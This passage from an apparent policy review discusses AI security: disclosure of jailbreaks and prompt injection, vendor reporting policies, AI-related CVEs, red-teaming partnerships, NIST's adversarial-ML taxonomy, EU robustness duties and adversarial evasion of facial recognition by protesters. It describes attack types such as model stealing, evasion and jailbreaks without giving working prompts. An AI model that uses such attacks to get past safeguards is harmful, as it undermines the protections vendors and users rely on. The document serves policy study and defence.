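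In *Securing AI* (2022), a CSET paper, Andrew Lohn and Wyatt Hoffman favour telling users about AI vulnerabilities. Vendors often cannot or will not fix these flaws, so users and their security teams have to make more of the decisions. Lohn and Hoffman also want people who find vulnerabilities to supply proofs of concept (working demonstrations of an attack). Vendors often tailor models to individual customers, so a demonstration helps each customer check whether their version is affected.

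They considered these demonstrations fairly safe to share because attacks on machine learning tended to be brittle and often failed outside the laboratory. That was reasonable in 2022 but is less convincing for chatbots. A jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to break its own rules, may be ordinary text that anyone can copy, and some jailbreaks work on several companies' models. It would be safer to give a working jailbreak to the affected vendors before posting it publicly.

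Musser and colleagues were more concerned that organisations were not sharing information at all. Companies that saw attacks on their AI systems had few trusted places to report them, and public databases mostly recorded accidents and misuse. The report suggests remedies ranging from informal meetings to a dedicated organisation. Even with a new forum, it notes, a company may prefer not to look for AI flaws because they attract a lot of attention.

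The report's discussion of transparency focuses on high-risk systems, such as those that influence decisions about housing, credit, jobs or healthcare. It proposes that people should generally know when such a system is assessing them. Many participants also wanted designers to disclose important trade-offs, for example between security and performance. They disagreed about how much more to disclose, and many stressed that vendors should not have to publish every vulnerability.

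That limit is sensible, but users need more detail if they are to take more responsibility. A hospital cannot guard against a specific flaw in a diagnostic model if the vendor has disclosed only a general trade-off. Confidential notices to customers would help and are compatible with the report's recommendations.

More recently, in *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. They still found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the same flaw could plausibly affect both. Someone who finds a flaw and wants to warn every affected developer must therefore fill in several forms, which have between 7 and 53 fields. Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports.

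Longpre and colleagues propose a single form with six required fields. The finder can download the finished report or send it to a choice of developers, coordinators and databases. The form accepts flaws of every kind, as Cattell and Ghosh wanted, and Ghosh is one of its lead authors. But it passes reports to existing bodies such as CERT and MITRE rather than replacing them, which looks more practical than a separate system. The form cannot make a vendor act on a report, and Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether it increases reporting or speeds up fixes.

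### What vendors and the CVE list accept

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors drawn from the research firm Gartner's market lists. Of these vendors, 96 (36 per cent) had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities, and only 18 per cent mentioned AI risks in their policies. Among companies that provide models, about half mentioned AI, and only 8 per cent had no channel.

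Piao and colleagues also counted how often policies explicitly accepted or excluded particular kinds of flaw:

| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised data access | 9 | 0 |
| Model stealing | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (made-up information) | 1 | 6 |

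Vendors readily accept reports of flaws that look like conventional security failures, such as one customer reading another's data. This supports the view in the 2023 report that existing processes can cover many AI vulnerabilities. Vendors are much less willing to accept reports about the content of a model's output, which supports Cattell and Ghosh's argument.

Eight vendors explained their exclusions by citing a lack of demonstrable impact, and seven said the model was behaving as expected. Only two said they could not patch the flaw, although Google also doubted that it could fully prevent jailbreaks. Disagreement about what counts as a vulnerability therefore seems to be a bigger obstacle to reporting than the difficulty of patching.

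A vendor whose written policy never mentions AI may still accept a good report about an AI vulnerability. Microsoft, Kumar's employer, made more AI-related changes to its disclosure policy than any other vendor in the study.

Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used a system of AI agents to sort about 128,000 entries on the CVE list from 2021 to 2025. The system classed roughly 2,000 of them (1.57 per cent) as relevant to AI. About two-thirds of these were conventional flaws in the AI supply chain. The rest, roughly 670 entries (0.52 per cent of all those sorted), involved adversarial attacks on AI. Disclosures of this kind have increased since 2024.

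Longpre and colleagues, by contrast, count only two CVE entries related to machine learning. Those entries date from 2020 and 2023, so the count is probably out of date, though they may also use a narrower definition. Maugeri's figure could be too high, because adversarial flaws are rare and wrongly flagging just one ordinary entry in 400 would add about 320 false cases. Even so, Proofpoint is very unlikely to be an isolated case now. The CVE list can evidently include AI vulnerabilities, but it does not indicate how many flaws went unreported or how many reports vendors rejected.

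The existing system also has less spare capacity than it did in 2023. At a forum the CVE Program (2026) held in July, participants described a sharp increase in work as people used AI to find flaws in ordinary software. Many of the reports were duplicates or false alarms, and participants found the workload hard to sustain. This leaves less time for flaws in AI models, which often take specialist knowledge to check. Musser and colleagues had already warned organisations not to hand AI vulnerabilities to existing security teams without extra training and resources.

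### Outside expertise and who pays for it

Most recently, in the July 2026 post announcing the External Red Team Alliance, Siva Kumar argued that outside expertise is "no longer supplemental to red teaming" and is in many cases essential. He said that many of the most dangerous failures take specialist, linguistic or regional knowledge to find, and that no single company has all of it. This is plausible, especially for products that people use in dozens of languages.

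Microsoft is making unrestricted gifts to 18 university labs and recruiting specialists for its own red-teaming exercises. The two gifts whose size is public are $25,000 each. One went to a group at NYU (2026) and the other to Emily Tseng's lab at the University of Washington (Pistorius, 2026, *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative*).

If every lab received the same amount, the total would be $450,000. By comparison, Microsoft paid 562 researchers more than $20 million for reporting flaws in the year to June 2026, an average of about $35,600 each, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges*. A $25,000 gift is probably too small to make a university lab dependent on Microsoft, but it won't pay for much testing.

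The connection is professional as well as financial. Tseng was a postdoctoral fellow at Microsoft Research until shortly before joining the university in spring 2026, and contributed to the company's AI safety work there. This shows how small the pool of experts is. It is not evidence of bias, and inside knowledge can make someone a better critic.

Longpre and colleagues distinguish between contracted evaluators, who work for the company whose system they test, and independent ones. The specialists who join Microsoft's exercises are closer to contracted evaluators. They can supply skills that Microsoft lacks and find flaws before a product's release, when outsiders may have no access to it. Kumar does not say whether they will be free to publish their findings. Microsoft also chose the university labs, though they have more freedom because they choose their own projects.

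Neither group can replace researchers the vendor did not choose, who may test products it would rather they left alone and publish the results over its objections. A gift also does not authorise anyone to attack a commercial system, so the legal risks remain. A lab in the alliance that finds a flaw in another company's product still needs somewhere to report it, and more than a third of the vendors that Piao and colleagues studied had no public channel for such reports.

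## Robustness as a requirement in regulation and standards

Disclosure deals with flaws after somebody has found them. A regulator could also require vendors to build systems that resist attack. Such a rule works only if vendors can meet it and somebody can check that they have, and both are in doubt for machine learning.

### The odds of a successful attack

In *Not with a Bug, But with a Sticker*, Siva Kumar and Anderson cite David Evans, a computer security professor at the University of Virginia, who told them that an operating system's protections are acceptable only if an attack has less than a 1 in 400 million chance of succeeding. Attacks on machine learning models succeed about half the time, even against the best known defences. That is 200 million times the limit for operating systems, so Siva Kumar and Anderson ask whether our standards for AI are really that much lower.

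Evans (2018) had made a similar comparison in a keynote talk, *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?* One slide appears to put an attacker's chances at 1 in 2^128 for cryptography, 1 in 2^32 for system security and about a half for the best-defended machine learning. As 2^32 is about 4.3 billion, the book may have put an attacker's chances against operating systems ten times higher than Evans did, though an error of that size would not undermine the argument.

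A bigger problem is that the two figures measure different things. The one for operating systems is a design target, best read as the chance that a single blind guess defeats a randomised protection. It does not measure how often computers get hacked, because real intruders seldom guess and instead look for a bug or steal a password. The figure for machine learning comes from experiments in which attackers calculate their moves, often with full knowledge of the model. If both figures assumed skilled attackers, operating systems would look much worse. The stakes also differ, since fooling a classifier produces one wrong answer, while defeating an operating system may give an intruder control of the whole machine.

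The success rate also depends heavily on the rules of the experiment. Evans described a test on images of handwritten digits in which attackers who knew about the defence succeeded between 1 and 68 per cent of the time, depending on which wrong answer they wanted and how much they could change the image.

The chance of a successful attack also depends on the number of attempts. If attempts were independent, ten attempts with a one-in-two chance each would succeed at least once 99.9 per cent of the time, whereas a million attempts with a 1 in 400 million chance each would do so only 0.25 per cent of the time. Attempts on a model are not independent, however. Evans reported that attacks on some images had still failed after 256,000 queries, while attacks on others succeeded after about 10,000.

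The comparison shows that designers of encryption and operating systems can calculate how hard certain attacks should be, which designers of machine learning systems usually can't do, but the ratio of 200 million does not measure relative risk. There is also good evidence that some attacks are easy. Evans's team altered malicious PDF files to evade a detector while keeping them harmful, and one simple change worked on 162 of 500 files. The book describes more than 300 Chinese-backed accounts that got past Twitter's spam filter by adding random characters to their posts.

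Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) write in the 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy that widely used machine learning algorithms still lack the kind of security proofs that exist for some cryptographic algorithms. Developers adopt defences because they seem to work, and a new attack may defeat them. Theoretical results also show that detecting adversarial inputs is as hard as classifying them correctly, and that if a language model has any chance of producing a forbidden output, some prompt exists that will trigger it.

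That last result does not establish how long an attacker would need to find the prompt. Vassilev and colleagues accept that testing before release can prevent many attacks and make the rest too much work for most attackers. This is compatible with Kumar's red team's hopeful forecast about prompt injection, because defenders can make an attack laborious without being able to prove that it is impossible.

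### What a rule can require

A rule against any successful attack would be unworkable. Researchers often define an adversarial example as an input with a small change that makes the model give a wrong answer. Evans pointed out that every model that sorts things into categories has such inputs near the boundaries, so banning them would amount to banning classifiers. The definition also covers only small changes, although attackers can make large ones, and it treats every error as equally serious.

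Siva Kumar recommended designing defences around what an adversary wants and can do. Regulators could write rules in the same way. For a malware detector, the relevant failure is a file that passes as harmless and still does damage, however much the attacker has altered it. Jane Pinelis, who led the testing of AI systems at the US Defense Department, prefers the term "justified confidence" to "trustworthiness" because confidence is easier to measure. Regulators could require vendors to justify that confidence by reporting which attacks they tested, how strong the attackers were and how often the attacks succeeded.

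The 2023 report by Musser and colleagues, which Kumar co-wrote, recommends that existing regulators with authority over cybersecurity explain how AI security fits within their powers and then write concrete guidance on minimum standards. A 2019 executive order had told agencies to document any authority they might have over AI, but many declined to respond or gave superficial answers. The workshop participants did not want comprehensive legislation on liability for AI vulnerabilities, because they thought the law was still too poorly understood.

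The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, might be able to address robustness with its existing powers. It has brought many cases against companies for failing to protect customers' data with "reasonable" security. Musser and colleagues thought it might treat the deployment of a vulnerable AI system similarly, especially if the company should have anticipated the weakness. It could also accuse a company of deception for advertising a model as robust when foreseeable attacks can defeat it. A deception case looks easier, since the FTC would only have to compare the product with the company's claims, while its authority over inadequate security is uncertain. But a company that makes no claims about robustness would face little risk of a deception case.

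Courts are unlikely to fill the gap soon, because disputes over security failures almost never end in a clear ruling on liability, even for ordinary software.

The report contains material for some of the minimum standards, though it does not draft them. For example, most machine learning libraries prepare images with default functions that are open to manipulation. Safer functions exist, but a developer who switches after training may have to retrain the model. A regulator could require the safer functions from the start and check for them by reading the code, without estimating any odds. This would require extra work from developers. One workshop participant remarked that adding a model to a product takes two lines of code, while adding defences can take hundreds. The report therefore also recommends that the government fund free, open-source security tools.

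### Test beds and audits

Musser and colleagues doubted that written standards would be enough. Machine learning has too many applications for a developer to determine from a general document whether a particular model is secure. They wanted the government to pick a few high-risk scenarios and provide test beds, or audit tools that vendors could use on their own models. Officials would then learn how vulnerable existing products were and whether they were improving.

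Their example was the Face Recognition Vendor Test, an ongoing voluntary programme that developers can use to look for bias in their systems. It suggests that a government can run a common test for a competitive industry. Security is harder to test than bias, however, because attackers change their methods in response to defences. A vendor could train its model to withstand a fixed set of attacks but leave it vulnerable to others. The test would need new attacks regularly, which would make it harder to compare results from year to year.

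Test results can change even when the attacks stay the same. Rathi and Nanaiah, in *What is 'red teaming' and how can it lead to safer AI?*, cite researchers at Duke who ran the same jailbreak prompts in January and February 2025. The prompts succeeded more often in February, and the results also varied with the user's location. A certificate based on a single test could therefore be out of date within weeks.

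Test conditions also matter. Siva Kumar and Anderson describe an experimental US Air Force system for detecting missiles that was 90 per cent accurate at first but only about 25 per cent accurate in field tests. It failed without being attacked, because it had learned to recognise missiles at an oblique angle but not vertical ones. A test bed that resembles the training data could similarly make a system seem safer from attack than it is. Musser and colleagues complained that research on attacks was often unrealistic too. Many experiments assume, for example, that the attacker can alter individual pixels in the image a model receives, which someone standing in front of a camera cannot do.

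*Ethical Testing in the Real World* (2020), by Kumar, Kendra Albert and three co-authors, reviewed papers on physical attacks against computer vision systems, such as those that recognise people. Many papers described their attacks as "real world" but included minimal physical testing and gave few details about the participants. An attack or a defence that works on a handful of people may not work on others with different faces or skin tones. A government test bed should therefore recruit a varied group and report results for each subgroup, as tests for bias already do.

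### NIST's answer to the charge of vagueness

The 2023 report described NIST's newly published voluntary risk framework as an important step. But it called current guidance on AI security "vague" and said the guidance neither set out concrete risks nor discussed suitable countermeasures. NIST had been working on the subject since 2019, and its three main documents show how far it has addressed the criticism.

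In *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning*, a draft known as IR 8269, Tabassi, Burns and colleagues (2019) sorted the field into attacks, defences and consequences. They treated consequences separately because the damage depends on the defences as well as on the attacker's intent. They also warned that defences often slow a model down or make it less accurate. An attacker can circumvent some defences by training a copy of the model and practising on it.

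A risk assessment under NIST's general guide covers threats, vulnerabilities, impacts and the likelihood of harm. Tabassi and colleagues matched their categories to the first three but did not try to quantify likelihood. NIST withdrew their draft in March 2023 and issued a new one. The report that criticised NIST's guidance came out a month later.

The final version of the new document, AI 100-2, appeared in January 2024. One of its four authors was Hyrum Anderson, who wrote the book with Kumar. Kumar was not an author of this edition or the next. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2024) classify attacks by five features:

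- whether the system predicts things or generates content
- how the system learns, and the stage at which the attack happens
- what the attacker wants
- what the attacker can control
- what the attacker knows about the system

A customer might copy a bank's credit model by querying it. This would be an attack on a predictive system after deployment, by someone who can send queries, knows little about how the model works and wants to extract confidential information. Limiting queries might stop the attack, but encrypting the training data would not. The classification is useful because it connects an attack to the defences that could plausibly prevent it.

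The March 2025 edition has new authors from the American and British government institutes for AI safety and security, and it adds a section on AI agents. It also gives each type of attack an identifier, such as NISTAML.022 for evasion. The resulting list is close to the catalogue of weaknesses that some of the CERT researchers suggested in 2020.

Both editions largely answer the complaint about concrete risks and countermeasures. The 2025 edition also states plainly that the countermeasures offer few guarantees. Results from papers on defences are routinely impossible to compare because the papers use different assumptions and methods. New defences often look strong until someone tries an attack that their inventors did not foresee, so Vassilev and colleagues want inventors to try to break their own work.

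They also explain that developers may have to choose between robustness and other qualities, including accuracy and fairness. In most cases no mathematical method identifies the best compromise, but it is possible to identify bad ones, where a developer could make a model more robust without making it less accurate. A regulator could reasonably object to such a design if it had reliable measurements of both qualities.

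Formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that a system behaves as specified, might eventually support a stricter rule. Engineers already use it in aviation and cryptography, but mainly where regulations require it, because it is expensive. This suggests that a mandate could encourage its use in AI too. But current methods cannot handle the largest models or frequent changes to a system's code.

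NIST still does not estimate how likely an attack is, a task it placed outside the scope of the 2024 edition. In both editions, it also declined to recommend an acceptable level of risk, on the grounds that this depends on the application. That position is reasonable for an agency issuing voluntary guidance on every kind of AI, but it leaves the minimum standards that Musser and colleagues asked for to the agencies that regulate banks, medical devices and other products.

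### Agreements in the US and a duty in Europe

Governments have since moved closer to the test beds that the 2023 report recommended. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). CAISI can evaluate models before and after release, and developers may supply versions with some or all safeguards removed. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* adds that the agreements build on earlier ones, which the parties renegotiated to reflect the current administration's priorities.

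Microsoft announced its agreements with CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute together. In *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, the company says it will work with NIST to develop shared datasets and more reproducible ways to test models against adversaries, building on research by Kumar's AI Red Team into detecting compromised models. With the British institute, Microsoft will study how to evaluate dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them.

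Microsoft compares this work to checking airbags, seatbelts and brakes. It promises to apply what it learns to how it designs, tests and deploys its systems, and to share the lessons. But its announcement includes no pass mark or penalty, whereas a car regulator can refuse to approve a car that fails. The agreements concentrate on national security and large-scale threats to public safety, while the 2023 report was concerned with high-risk systems such as those used in lending. A bank's credit model could therefore be easy to manipulate without ever coming to CAISI's attention.

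Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act legally obliges those responsible for high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It lists poisoning and evasion among the attacks they should guard against where appropriate. The article sets no maximum success rate for attackers, but it requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks, which is sensible given the state of measurement that Vassilev and colleagues describe.

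The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for some and August 2, 2028 for others (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). If no good benchmarks exist by then, "appropriate" will probably mean that a company followed common practice and kept records of its tests. That would be weaker than a measured standard but stronger than voluntary guidance.

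### When the attacker is a dissident

All these proposals assume that more robustness is better. The main objection comes from *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Albert, Penney and colleagues, 2020), which Kumar co-wrote. It argues that people who attack AI systems are sometimes resisting an abuse of power, so a stronger defence can help the abuser. A facial recognition system cannot distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber. The paper cites a 2019 US military research programme that aimed to make machine learning safe and "incapable of being deceived", but whose announcement did not specify whom the systems should be safe from.

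They describe three uses of attacks that many people would support. Someone who suspects that a company put their photograph in a facial recognition database could use membership inference to find out, and perhaps take the company to court. A photographer at a protest could alter pictures slightly before posting them, so that software does not pick out the faces. And researchers could extract a lender's model to see whether it takes account of race or gender. (The paper calls this last attack model inversion, though copying a model is usually called model stealing.)

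Their main example is a government that uses facial recognition to suppress a peaceful protest:

1. The protesters cover their faces with masks.
2. The government adopts software that can recognise partly covered faces, and the protesters switch to clothing with patterns designed to confuse it.
3. The government defends its system with a newly released toolkit from the Chinese company Baidu. The protesters put on 3D-printed glasses that make the software misidentify them.
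4. The government gives up on faces and identifies people by their irises or the way they walk.

Albert and colleagues concede that the example may seem far-fetched. It also combines two harms. At steps 2 and 3 the defences work, and the government can identify people who were trying to stay anonymous. At step 4 the defences have failed, and the government turns to something more intrusive. So the example does not show that weaker defences would leave protesters better off in the end. A government with enough money might adopt iris scanning or gait recognition anyway.

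The protesters' methods may also be less useful than the example implies. Kumar and Anderson's book shows a sweater whose pattern hides its wearer from object-recognition software, but according to the caption, it works only in controlled settings and generally fails against real surveillance. The case for leaving room for attacks is therefore stronger for audits, where researchers can take their time and send many queries, than for protesters who need to evade a camera on the first attempt.

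### Safeguards borrowed from the spyware trade

Authoritarian governments have bought commercial spyware to track activists and journalists, and campaigners, officials and companies have drawn up measures to limit that trade. Albert and colleagues adapt these measures for machine learning rather than propose to stop work on defences. Vendors would commit to the United Nations' principles on business and human rights, investigate how customers might use their products and refuse to sell to governments with poor records. They would also refuse to help a customer harden a system against, for example, protesters resisting facial recognition.

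Systems could also be built to log and report how people use them and what attacks they face, or to shut down when they detect misuse. Engineers would be expected to ask how customers deploy the systems they secure.

Albert and colleagues acknowledge that voluntary measures have struggled to prevent systematic abuses by spyware customers. Their proposed log of attacks is a safeguard only if someone trustworthy reads it, and in a police state it could become a list of dissidents. In 2018 Kumar and other co-authors had recommended logging attacks so that investigators could trace the attackers. The proposed restrictions on customers are also difficult to apply to free software. The open-source tools that the 2023 report wanted the government to fund would be available to repressive governments as well as to hospitals.

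The same is true of public testing. The Face Recognition Vendor Test, the report's model for a test bed, covers the technology used in the protest example. A version that tested security would help vendors make facial recognition harder to evade, whoever their customers were.

### Whether one mandate can serve both aims

A mandate can avoid some of this conflict by giving people another way to get what they could otherwise get only through an attack. If a lender must let independent auditors examine its model, researchers have less reason to steal a copy, and the lender can protect it from competitors. Defences against membership inference stop strangers from learning that someone was a hospital patient, but they also stop people from finding out that a company used their photograph. A right to ask the company would help those people without weakening the protection for patients. The 2023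 report's proposal to tell people when a high-risk system is assessing them is a modest step in this direction. Researchers would still need permission to test what a company told them, which is one reason the safe harbors discussed earlier matter here.

This approach does not work for protesters, because a government that wants to identify them will not offer them a lawful way to remain anonymous. The EU's AI Act classes remote biometric identification as high-risk, so where the Act permits such a system, Article 15 requires it to resist outsiders who try to change its results. Those outsiders include protesters in adversarial glasses as well as criminals. Exempting systems that people have good reason to resist from this requirement would not help much, because it would also make it easier for criminals to impersonate innocent people and get them arrested.

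The better remedy is to restrict the surveillance itself. By the time Albert and colleagues wrote, several American cities had banned their police from using facial recognition.
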